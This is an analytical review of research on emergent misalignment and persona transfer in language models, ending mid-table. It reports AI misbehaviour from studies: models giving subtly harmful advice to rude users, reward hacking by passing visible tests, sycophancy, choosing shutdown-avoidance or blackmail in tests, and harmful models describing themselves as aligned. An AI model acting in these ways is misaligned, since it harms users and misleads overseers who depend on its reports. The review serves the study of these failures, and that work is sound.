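Costa and Vicente tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. They compared each original chat model with a copy fine-tuned on insecure code and a control copy fine-tuned on secure code. Every version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as each one. One question asks how strongly the character agrees, from 0 to 5, that all children need to learn respect for authority. Each character answered each question ten times, giving about 30,000 answers per version.

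Two of the measures come from Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. *Susceptibility* (*S*) is how much the characters differ from one another. For each question, one averages each character's ten answers and takes the standard deviation of those averages across the characters. *S* is the mean of these standard deviations over all the questions. *Robustness* (*R*) is how repeatable the answers are:

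*R* = 1 / (average standard deviation of one character's repeated answers to one question).

Suppose three characters give these average answers to the question about authority:

| | Thief | Innkeeper | Constable | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.82 |
| After fine-tuning | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.36 |

The differences between characters have almost tripled by this measure, although the innkeeper and the constable now give the same answer. Robustness (*R*) depends on the individual answers behind these averages. If the innkeeper answers 3 nine times and 4 once, the standard deviation is 0.32. If that were typical, *R* would be 3.2. Five answers of 0 and five of 5 would give a standard deviation of 2.6 and, if typical, an *R* of 0.4.

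The third measure, the *participation ratio*, concerns the model's activations. Costa and Vicente gave the three versions of Qwen3-235B prompts for 1,000 personas and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the independent directions in which the personas differ, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three directions with a variance of 4 each give 144 / 48 = 3. If the variances are 10, 1 and 1, the total is still 12, but the ratio falls to 144 / 102, or about 1.4, because the personas differ mostly along one direction. Moving every persona the same distance in a dark direction would not change the ratio.

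| Measure | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answers at 0 or 5 (originally 19%) | 73% | 48% |
| Change in susceptibility, average of four models | +70% | Smaller in every model |
| Change in robustness, average of four models | −75% | −60% |
| Change in Qwen3's participation ratio, last layer | −10.5% | About −3.5% |

### Is "collapse" the right word?

Characters' average answers moved further apart, but a collapse can still make some characters more alike, as the example with the innkeeper and the constable shows. When a model stops using the middle of the scale, characters with moderate views move to one end or the other. Those at opposite ends then differ more, while those at the same end become harder to tell apart.

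An earlier abstract by Costa and Vicente presented susceptibility as a measure of the model's ability to differentiate characters. On that interpretation, harmful training would have improved the ability it was supposed to damage. The later version uses the shift to extreme answers as the main evidence and susceptibility only as a convenient summary. This is a better use of susceptibility because *S* doesn't depend on whether a character's answers suit its persona. If a thief and a constable swapped all their answers, *S* would stay the same.

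Costa and colleagues had measured 15 ordinary models, and the most susceptible scored only 1.6 times as high as the least, so a 70% rise in susceptibility is larger than the whole difference between those models. Robustness varied much more, by a factor of 33. A 75% fall would take GPT-4.1 from 14.5 to about 3.6, slightly above what Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3 scored without any harmful fine-tuning. Low robustness alone is therefore not a sign that a model's characters have collapsed.

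Much of the loss of repeatability also occurred in the control models. A 75% fall in *R* means that the typical standard deviation quadrupled, and a 60% fall means that it grew two and a half times. But when a character's ten answers to a question varied, they usually stayed within one point of each other in the control models, while in the insecure models they differed by at least two points in 49% to 74% of cases. GPT-4o's answers differed by four or five points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question after training on insecure code, for two after training on secure code, and for none before either kind of training.

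The internal evidence is weaker. Averaged over Qwen3's 94 layers, the change in the participation ratio differed by only about half a percentage point between the two fine-tuned versions. The clear difference was in the final layers, where steering a persona does almost nothing. That difference may mean that the model was about to start its replies in more similar ways, even if the personas remained as distinct as before. Costa and Vicente also trained only one model per condition, so the difference could partly be due to chance in training.

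"Coarsening" describes these results better than "collapse" because the characters still differed, though more crudely and less reliably. A stronger test of collapse would check whether a classifier could still identify each character from its answers, and whether those answers still suited the persona.

### Ruling out simpler kinds of damage

A model that had become generally less capable might also give erratic answers, so Costa and Vicente tested all four models on 228 knowledge questions from 57 subjects, without personas. They found no clear loss of accuracy after training on insecure code. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about 2.3 percentage points lower, but the range of uncertainty included zero.

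They also checked whether the fine-tuned models could still follow the questionnaire's instructions. GPT-4o received a table that matched the letters A to F with the numbers 0 to 5, and had to reply with the number for a given letter. All three versions answered correctly 300 times out of 300. The extreme answers therefore didn't come from an inability to pick a number.

Both tests require only very short replies, and some of the models had trouble with longer ones. On open-ended questions, Qwen3's coherence score fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 51.2 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 45.6 after fine-tuning on secure code. GPT-4o's stayed at 95.8 after insecure code, which makes it the cleanest case of the four. Costa and Vicente left out a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, because both fine-tuned versions answered most ordinary questions with code. Robustness fell by about 35% in both versions,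 so the harmful content made little difference for that model.

The pattern extended beyond moral questions. On a standard personality questionnaire, GPT-4o chose an endpoint of the scale 30% of the time before fine-tuning, 60% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 27% after fine-tuning on secure code. Susceptibility rose 88% after insecure code and 1% after secure code. Robustness fell 77% after insecure code and 57% after secure code. Fine-tuning of any kind seems to make characters' answers less repeatable, while the shift to extreme answers seems to depend more on the harmful content.

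Training on bad medical, financial and sports advice had similar but smaller effects on two Qwen models, which were also trained more gently. Susceptibility rose by 4% to 16% after training on the bad advice, but fell by 2% and 13% after training on good medical advice. Robustness fell by 38% to 47% with the bad advice and by 26% with the good advice.

### A darker character or a damaged one?

Costa and Vicente found that models fine-tuned on insecure code, when answering moral questions without a persona, kept their high ratings for care and fairness and raised their ratings for loyalty, authority and purity. They also had the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 play eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a cult lieutenant. These characters gave care and fairness low ratings, even when they rated loyalty, authority or purity highly. Costa and Vicente interpret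 the fine-tuned models' loss of moral distinctions as a sign that the assistant itself had collapsed, rather than been replaced by a villain.

The comparison rules out only villains who are open about their values, since a con artist would also claim to care about fairness. A model that had learned to agree with almost everything would produce the same high ratings, without any change in how it represents characters. Qwen3.5 did not fit the pattern, because it still rated purity lower than the other values.

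Other research suggests that the model's other characters largely survive harmful training. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped the directions for a range of personality traits and found that their arrangement changed little between aligned models and harmfully fine-tuned copies. Some directions from the original model could still control the copies. Removing them raised misalignment above 40%, and strengthening them reduced it to less than 3%. These results are compatible with a 10% fall in the participation ratio at one layer, but not with the model losing most of its distinctions between characters.

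There is also direct evidence that one character can change without fine-tuning damaging the others. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a direction for a misaligned persona in Qwen2.5-32B and transplanted it into a model that shared only its pre-training. This caused broad misalignment, though in only 2.8% of answers. Fine-tuning used the direction with some training methods but not others, so different methods may cause misalignment in different ways.

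Yet harmful fine-tuning seems to do more than assign a new role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined the direction in a model's internal representations that separates true statements from false ones. Fine-tuning on a persona barely changed this direction (its cosine similarity to the original was about 0.97), but harmful fine-tuning changed it much more (about 0.58). The paper concludes that role-play selects a persona, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. A change in how a model represents truth could affect all its characters without making them harder to tell apart.

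Costa and Vicente suggest an experiment that could distinguish the two accounts. A developer would fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to keep giving its original answers when playing other characters. If the assistant still became harmful but characters not included in that training stayed distinct and consistent, the result would show that replacement can happen without collapse.

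### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

A replacement character should also have a reasonably consistent view of itself, and early results suggested that it did. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, the more harmful models generally rated themselves as more harmful (rank correlation of 0.79).

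Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that this depends on the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets and asked the resulting models 350 questions designed to bring out harmful replies. They also showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled more.

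| Training data | Chose the misaligned AI | Questions with a harmful reply in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, sports and medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row "coherent" and the others "inverted". Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply. In another test, each model saw one of its own replies beside an invented one and chose which it was more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice picked its own harmful replies 99% of the time, while the model trained on insecure code did so only 14% of the time. But the invented reply was always the opposite of the real one in harmfulness, so a model that always claimed the harmless reply would get the same result without recognising its own replies. The test therefore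 largely measures the same thing as the question about which AI the model resembles.

The inverted models' descriptions of themselves may contradict their behavior less than they seem to. The last column counts a question if even one of ten replies was harmful. A model with a 30% chance of giving a harmful reply each time would score 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰), even though most of its replies would be harmless and could fairly be called "aligned". The inverted models also didn't rate themselves as fully aligned. They scored 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), compared with 0.04 for the original model.

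The reason for the split is unknown. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average, so the form of the data can affect how far misalignment spreads. But the legal and security datasets also contained advice, so form alone can't explain why those models called themselves aligned. The three datasets that produced coherent models came from the same earlier study, and the other three did not, so a difference in how researchers wrote the examples could be responsible.

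The evidence from activations is also inconclusive. Weckauff and colleagues found that the direction for harmful replies was almost at right angles to the direction for describing oneself as misaligned, so a model could acquire one trait without the other. But the two directions were almost at right angles in the coherent models too. They also came from different tasks, which could explain the angle.

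The training data therefore affects how a model describes itself as well as the kind of harm it does, which makes it even less likely that the same villainous character is behind every case. Each dataset could still bring out its own character. An inverted model, for example, could be playing a liar, or someone who gives dangerous advice and believes it is good. But the persona explanation didn't predict which character each dataset would bring out.

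In Costa and Vicente's study, the models that kept rating care and fairness highly on the moral questionnaire were trained on insecure code, which produced an inverted model in Weckauff and colleagues' study. Those high ratings may therefore be part of a flattering self-description instead of a sign of collapse. Giving the same questionnaire to a model trained on bad financial advice would test this. If it rated care and fairness low, as the toxic characters did, a change of character would explain that model's answers better than collapse would.

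## Traits that pass from story characters to the assistant

In most studies of emergent misalignment, the assistant gives the bad advice or writes the faulty code in the training examples. But the assistant can also pick up traits from other characters in the training text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that chat models fine-tuned on short stories about people took on habits and preferences from those characters and showed them in ordinary conversations with users. No AI appears in the stories, and the training included no instruction to imitate anyone.

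Earlier experiments used text with a more obvious connection to the assistant, such as descriptions of chatbots and stories about AIs.

### Learning a habit from a description

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) reports the Pangolin experiment mentioned earlier, in which GPT-3 learned from descriptions alone to answer in German. Pangolin was one of seven invented chatbots. The others included Albatross, which answered every question wrongly, and Aardvark, which replied to the name of a country with its dialling code.

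Repeating a single description of each chatbot 300 times had little effect. The model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases, it did so 17% of the time. Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot did, but larger models were better at behaving that way themselves.

In a follow-up, Berglund and colleagues rewarded a small model for its film reviews, giving a little for a positive tone and much more for writing in German. A model that had trained on the description of Pangolin soon wrote in German 88% of the time, while one without that training never discovered the larger reward. The rewards also made the first model tend to answer in German when the prompt named a different chatbot, even though the description concerned only Pangolin.

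### Stories about good and bad AIs

A description can also affect an assistant it doesn't name. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus machine-written documents (about 1% of the total) about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs made bad choices in one model's documents and good choices in the other's.

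The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI to avoid shutdown, say, or to gain resources. Some questions matched situations in the added documents, and others did not:

| Pre-training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
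| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which extended to questions they didn't cover and lasted through post-training. The model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, when both had identical post-training and a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The good examples lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, and they did not prevent emergent misalignment.

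The evidence about bad examples is much weaker. They made no difference to the other questions. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% could mean the model was choosing more randomly rather than becoming more harmful. After post-training, the model with bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences.

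It is unclear how early such text has to appear. In Tice and colleagues' post-trained models, adding good examples only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout (15.2% misaligned choices, compared with 13.2%). *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that starting early worked better. It added first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the training documents, and adding them only at a late stage did not improve the model's choices in dilemmas about AI risk. The results may differ because the two projects used different material.

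Stories about AIs also affect much larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Training on these stories and other documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written with blackmail in mind. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have linked good conduct partly to the character named Claude, and the stories were meant to make the model predict better behavior from AIs in general.

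### Human helpers and rude visitors

*Story Imprinting* uses stories with no AIs in them. For its first experiment, a language model wrote stories in which one person asks another for advice on an everyday matter, such as planning a trip. In most of them, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In the others, the person seeking help suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. Each story became a training example in which a user asks for a story and the assistant writes it. The request never mentions the helper's behaviour.

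The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, with sabotage in 0, 100 or 2,000 of them. Another model then played users who asked for advice in situations the stories had not covered. In one conversation, a fine-tuned assistant gave careful advice about a circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing it after the user became rude.

With 100 sabotage stories (1.7% of the total), the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. With no sabotage stories, it did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

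Some of this may have been the assistant giving in, since an insult can look like a rejection of the advice and an assistant eager to please might take the advice back. A second test therefore used insults unrelated to the advice. For example, a user who has mentioned using supplemental oxygen at home calls the assistant's writing dull, then asks whether to read by an LED candle or a wax one. After 2,000 sabotage stories, GPT-4.1 recommended the dangerous option to rude users 8.4% to 64.4% of the time, depending on the question, but it almost never did so after 100 stories.

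The evidence that the trait transferred is strong for 2,000 stories, but the 16% result after 100 stories may partly reflect a greater willingness to give in. The model Kimi-K2.6 did recommend the dangerous option 3.2% to 21.5% of the time after only 100 stories, but on one of the four questions it did so 12.6% of the time without any sabotage stories.

### A dislike that nobody mentions

In the second experiment, the helper always gives good advice and never expresses a preference. Half of the conversations are about spreadsheets, and in the other half the helper offers emotional support, for instance after the death of a pet. The sets of stories differ only in their narration. In one, the helper's fingers move eagerly to the keyboard when spreadsheets come up, and in another they pause in mid-air. Two judge models removed any story whose narration stated the helper's attitude directly.

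After fine-tuning, Kimi-K2.6 had to say which of two tasks it would prefer:

| Helper's attitude in the stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films and books |
|---|---|---|
| Likes spreadsheets, dislikes emotional support | 66% | 61% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Dislikes spreadsheets, likes emotional support | 16% | 32% |

All three sets drew their conversations from the same pool, so the differences should come from the narration. It isn't clear how much the dislike of spreadsheets contributed to the fall from 43% to 16%, because the same helpers also enjoyed giving emotional support. The liking for spreadsheets carried over to logic puzzles, which the stories never mentioned, but the dislike hardly carried over.

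The effect appeared with other subjects too. Stories about helpers who liked Latin and disliked botany raised how often the model chose Latin from 36% to 81%, while stories with these preferences reversed lowered it to 22%.

### Bees and crows

These experiments can't show which characters influence the assistant most, because each training set contains only one kind of helper. *Story Imprinting* therefore combines two kinds in a *rival pair*. The helper is friendly and useful in 4,000 stories, and dismissive and eager to end the conversation in another 4,000. In half of each group, the person seeking help forbids something, such as using a particular tool. After that, the friendly helper includes facts about bees in every reply, and the dismissive helper includes facts about crows.

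These habits are *tracers*. An assistant would hardly bring up bees unless it had picked up the habit from a character, so the animal it mentions when a user forbids something shows which characters have influenced it.

Bees might simply be easier to learn than crows, so the researchers trained further models with the animals swapped. The figures in this example are invented, but their averages match the real result:

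| Training set | Friendly helper's habit | Dismissive helper's habit |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly helpers have bees | Bees: 60% | Crows: 5% |
| Friendly helpers have crows | Crows: 40% | Bees: 15% |
| Average | 50% | 10% |

Bees have an advantage here, averaging 37.5% against 22.5% for crows. But each kind of helper is paired with each animal once, so the advantage cancels out in the bottom row, and the remaining 40-point difference comes from the characters.

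In the experiment, Kimi-K2.6 showed the friendly helper's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive helper's in about 10%. It also adopted this useful, polite helper's habit more often than those of four other characters: a sarcastic helper, a saboteur, a peer who asked as many questions as he answered, and a polite person seeking help. The comparison with the person seeking help was the closest, at about 30% to 20%. The assistant adopts habits more often from characters who resemble it, which *Story Imprinting* calls the *affinity effect*.

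In a smaller test with no good helper, the assistant generally took on more traits from a saboteur who sounded like an expert than from a character who openly avoided helping. A character's helpful manner may therefore influence the assistant more than good intentions do.

The affinity effect also appears in personas other than the default assistant. When a system prompt made the same fine-tuned models dismissive, they switched to the dismissive helper's animal, and a sarcastic prompt worked the same way. The models had learned both habits, and their persona determined which one appeared. Prompts for the saboteur and the peer had weaker effects, mostly suppressing the friendly helper's habit.

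Another rival was sarcastic, put answers in numbered lists and ended every reply in French. As the researchers added these features to the system prompt one at a time, the rival's animal generally became more common and the friendly helper's became rarer. The rival's animal was already more common than the helper's with two of the three features in place.

Traits can also transfer without post-training. The researchers trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 on the stories alone, with no user or assistant in the format, then gave it sample dialogues that established a character. When that character was a helpful AI assistant, it showed the helpful characters' habit in all five rival pairs. Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television, showed more of the dismissive and sarcastic characters' habits. The base model had no default assistant during this training, so it must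 have linked each habit to a kind of person. The transfer was much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary pre-training text, so a few such stories in a real training run might have little effect.

### Mugs from Yale and Wichita State

If the assistant learns most from characters who resemble it, tracers can show which characters those are. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for the helper's university, then filled it with an elite name such as Yale or a less prestigious one such as Wichita State. The name appeared only on things like mugs and sweatshirts. When the other person was confused, helpers from one group of universities brought up otters and helpers from the other group brought up octopuses. The researchers again swapped the animals between the groups.

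GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' habit in 21.7%. In further stories, helpers argued about whether to give priority to people alive today or to future generations. The model favoured future generations in 54.8% of its answers when elite helpers had argued for them, and in 21.1% when elite helpers had argued for the present. Trust in prestigious sources might explain the change of opinion, but it doesn't explain why the model mentioned otters.

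The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Across six versions, with three pairs of animals and two amounts of narration, the gap always favoured the elite helpers but ranged from 3 to 28 points. The headline figures come from the version with the largest gap. Kimi-K2.6 showed a gap of more than 30 points with one set of training settings and no clear gap with another.

The cause of the gap is also uncertain. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the model represents the assistant as similar to people from elite universities, perhaps because both have technical expertise. But a model has probably read far more about Yale than about Wichita State, and habits linked to a familiar name may be easier to learn. To test this, a system prompt could have the model play a Wichita State graduate. If that character preferred the less prestigious group's animal, similarity would be the better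 explanation.

### Is the model only copying patterns of words?

A trait could pass from story characters to the assistant through word association alone, even if the model has learned nothing about characters. For example, if "crow" often follows "don't" in the stories, a model trained on them may mention crows whenever a user writes "don't".

The system prompts are good evidence against this, because the animal changes with the assistant's persona even though the weights and the user's prohibition stay the same. The model might instead have learned a pattern of tone, in which a prohibition after several friendly replies leads to bees. The researchers tested this by putting the prohibition in the user's first message, before the assistant had written anything. Both habits became less common, but the friendly helper's still appeared more often than the rival's. Tone may therefore strengthen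 the effect, but it isn't the whole cause.

The sabotage experiment is less decisive. The harmful advice was different in every situation, so the model can't have copied it word for word. But the insults in both the stories and the tests followed a formula that included swearing and at least one sentence in capitals, so the assistant may have learned to react to these instead of to the insult.

The spreadsheet stories contain no choices between tasks, so the model couldn't have copied its answers from them. However, it may have learned that spreadsheets are unpleasant rather than that helpful people dislike them. Stories in which friendly helpers enjoy spreadsheets and dismissive ones hate them could distinguish these explanations. The positive and negative associations with spreadsheets would largely cancel out, while the affinity effect would make the assistant like spreadsheets, as the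 friendly helpers do.

### Does this contradict the persona selection model?

In the persona selection model, training examples are evidence about who is writing, but an honest assistant and a malicious one could both write a story about a saboteur on request. *Story Imprinting* argues that this complicates the theory, as does its finding of a habit of discussing bees after a prohibition, which probably doesn't belong to any persona from pre-training.

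The conflict largely disappears if training can change what a persona does as well as how much weight it has. For just two personas, the chance that the assistant mentions bees is

P(bees) = P(bees | helpful) × P(helpful) + P(bees | dismissive) × P(dismissive).

Suppose the assistant is helpful with probability 0.9 and dismissive with probability 0.1. The model then learns from stories that helpful people mention bees after half of all prohibitions, and that dismissive people mention crows equally often. The assistant will now mention bees after 45% of prohibitions and crows after 5%, even though the probabilities of the two personas haven't changed. If a system prompt swaps those probabilities, the assistant will mention bees after 5% of prohibitions and crows after 45%.

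On this account, insecure code mainly changes which persona the assistant is likely to be, while the stories change what helpful personas are like. Marks and colleagues already explain Pangolin in a similar way, saying that a model can learn facts about the Assistant from documents, just as it learns facts about the world. *Story Imprinting* extends this to facts about a kind of person. The affinity effect might also help explain why human-written documents about villains had so little effect on emergent misalignment, since a villain has little in common with a helpful assistant.

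The extended theory is harder to test, because it can explain a new habit either by a change of persona or by a change in what a persona does. *Story Imprinting* proposes more generally that a habit transfers when the model's internal state after the prohibition is similar in the story and in the chat. This is also hard to test if the only evidence of similarity is that the habit transferred. Before fine-tuning, researchers could measure how close the assistant is to each character in the model's activations, then use those measurements to predict which animal the assistant will mention.

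Marks and colleagues expect the assistant to draw on other AIs as role models, because one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI. But *Story Imprinting* reports a preliminary result that is harder to reconcile with the theory. The assistant did not take on significantly more traits from stories about AIs than from stories about humans. Tice and colleagues showed that good AI characters can improve an assistant, but did not compare them with good human characters. Repeating their experiment with human characters making the same choices would show whether it matters that the role models are AIs.

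## Why a trained trait stays with one persona or spreads

What a chatbot learns while being trained in one personality can spread to its others, even when the company trains each personality under its own system prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case.

### A habit from the Nerdy personality

ChatGPT users could once choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt began by describing an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". OpenAI trained the model for this personality using reinforcement learning, with a reward for the nerdy style. The reward also turned out to favour mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

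Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose further with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of the word, so its responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The remaining third came from conversations without the personality. During training, OpenAI found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although only answers given under the prompt could earn the reward.

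It may seem odd that a habit could be so concentrated in one personality and yet spread so evenly. A simple model shows how both can be true. A network gives every possible next word a score, and the odds of a word grow exponentially with its score. Suppose training adds the same amount *b* to the score of "goblin" in every context. Then, in every context,

odds afterwards = *e*^*b* × odds before.

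If *b* is 1.1, the odds triple. They might go from 0.03 to 0.09 in a playful conversation and from 0.0003 to 0.0009 in an ordinary one. The playful conversation still has a hundred times as many goblins, as it did before. The concentration of goblins there may therefore be due as much to the playful prompt as to the reward.

### Two ways out of the personality

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

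1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature.
3. The model mentions creatures more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Developers use some of these answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on them makes the habit stronger.

The habit can spread beyond the Nerdy personality at two points in this loop. First, the weight changes that earn a reward under the Nerdy prompt can also affect answers without it. The parallel rise during training is evidence for this. Second, reusing the model's answers puts the habit into training data for other purposes. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

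OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction.

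The reuse of answers could explain the rise in GPT-5.5, but the faulty reward could also have played a part in that model's training. OpenAI could separate the two effects by fine-tuning the same starting model twice, once with the creature examples and once without them.

Even that comparison might miss something, because a habit can pass through text that doesn't display it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports experiments with 14 unusual habits, in which a student model trained on the outputs of a model that had one of them. Removing every explicit demonstration of the habit from the training data hardly changed how often the student confessed to having it. One habit, growing steadily more peppy over a conversation, transferred even through one-turn examples, which can't show it. Confessing to a habit is different from displaying it, and confession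 rates depended strongly on how the question was worded. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would mention goblins after a word filter was applied to its training data, though it suggests that some mentions might remain.

### The persona hierarchy model

Other traits trained under a system prompt stay with that prompt. To explain the difference, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that the default assistant's persona influences the model in every context, and that a system prompt adds a local persona on top of it. In this account, a trait spreads when the prompt evokes a persona close to the default, because training then changes the default persona too. If the prompt evokes a very different persona, training mostly changes the local one, and the trait stays there. The affinity effect in *Story Imprinting* would fit this idea, since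 a character who resembles the assistant would share more with the default.

They began with a small experiment, in which a system prompt only partly overrode the model's default behavior. Qwen3-4B originally accepted no harmful requests, and a system prompt telling it to accept them all raised the rate to 76.1%. After fine-tuning without a system prompt, it accepted 100%, and a prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests lowered the rate only to 26.2%.

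For the main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, agreeing with the user's wrong answers, and "reward hacking", which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They trained each behaviour under 15 different system prompts, which makes 120 fine-tuned models in all. They then tested every model under its own training prompt and under others, leaving out prompts that asked for the behaviour. The *narrowness* of a trait is

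narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts.

The following results, in percentages and percentage points, cover the range:

| Behaviour and training prompt | Training prompt | Other prompts | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, "You are a helpful assistant" (Llama) | 87.9 | 87.1 | 0.8 |
| Goblins, "You are a helpful assistant" (Qwen) | 56.0 | 39.4 | 16.6 |
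| Goblins, average of three other training prompts | 63.8 | 0.4 | 63.4 |

A score near zero indicates spread only if the model learned the behaviour, so one has to check the rates too. The formula also doesn't subtract the rate of the behaviour under each prompt before training, so a prompt that already encouraged goblins would make the trait look narrower than training had made it.

Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt was from the default in the models before fine-tuning. They fed in 10,000 web texts under each prompt, averaged the activations at the last token of the input, and compared this average with the one for no system prompt. The further a prompt was from the default, the narrower the trait tended to be, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, averaged over the four behaviours. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for about half of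 the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat distance as a guide to which prompts will confine a trait better, not as an estimate of how far it will spread.

Distance from the default could also measure something simpler than a persona. An unusual prompt is easy to recognise, so the model may find it easy to learn "do this only when you see that prompt". One of the prompts was a random string of word fragments, which has no persona to speak of. A further experiment with Llama bears on this. The researchers trained it on risky financial advice under four unusual prompts and measured misaligned answers to questions outside finance:

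| Training prompt | With the prompt (%) | Other prompts (%) | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A homunculus born from alchemy | 67.0 | 27.7 | 39.3 |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8 | 40.3 | 20.5 |
| A random deployment code | 60.7 | 49.3 | 11.4 |
| A session number | 57.1 | 48.8 | 8.2 |

All four prompts are easy to recognise, but the trait spread least when it was trained with the homunculus prompt. This favours the persona explanation, although one persona and three arbitrary prompts are a small sample.

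### Where the model keeps the trait

If broad and narrow traits depend on different parts of the model's persona, they might also depend on different parts of its input. Zhao and colleagues tested this by *patching*. While a fine-tuned model read its input, they replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model, either across the system prompt or across the few tokens, identical in every conversation, that mark the start of the assistant's reply.

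In models whose goblin mentions stayed with one prompt, patching the system prompt greatly reduced the mentions, while patching the opening tokens did little. The reverse was true in the model trained as "a helpful assistant", whose goblin mentions spread. Reward hacking followed the same trend across prompts, though less clearly. In the helpful-assistant version, patching the opening tokens at a single layer cut the reward hacking rate from 72% to 46%.

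A trait that depends on tokens common to every conversation can appear in every conversation. It's less clear that those tokens carry a default persona, because a model that had learned only to mention goblins whenever it starts a reply, with no change in its character, would produce the same result.

### Bringing a persona closer to the default

Correlation and patching don't show whether closeness to the default causes a trait to spread, so Zhao and colleagues tried to change that closeness. In one experiment, they first trained a behaviour without a system prompt, then trained a second behaviour under a character's prompt. Training the goblin behaviour first moved the characters' activations closer to the default, and the narrowness of sycophancy learned afterwards fell from 20.7 points to 7.4.

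When both stages taught the same behaviour, narrowness fell much further, from 63.5 to 4.8 for goblins. Much of this drop is expected, because the first stage had already raised the goblin rate under all prompts. But the same second-stage training also spread much further to other prompts in a model that had already learned the behaviour as the default assistant. It left the goblin rate under those prompts at 0.4% when used alone, but raised it from 46.4% to 68.0% after the first stage.

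In another experiment, they trained the model under a character's prompt to give the replies it would give with no prompt, using 8,000 web texts unrelated to any of the behaviours. For the playful mentor, this removed more than nine-tenths of the distance from the default. Traits that the model then learned under the mentor prompt spread more widely:

| | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
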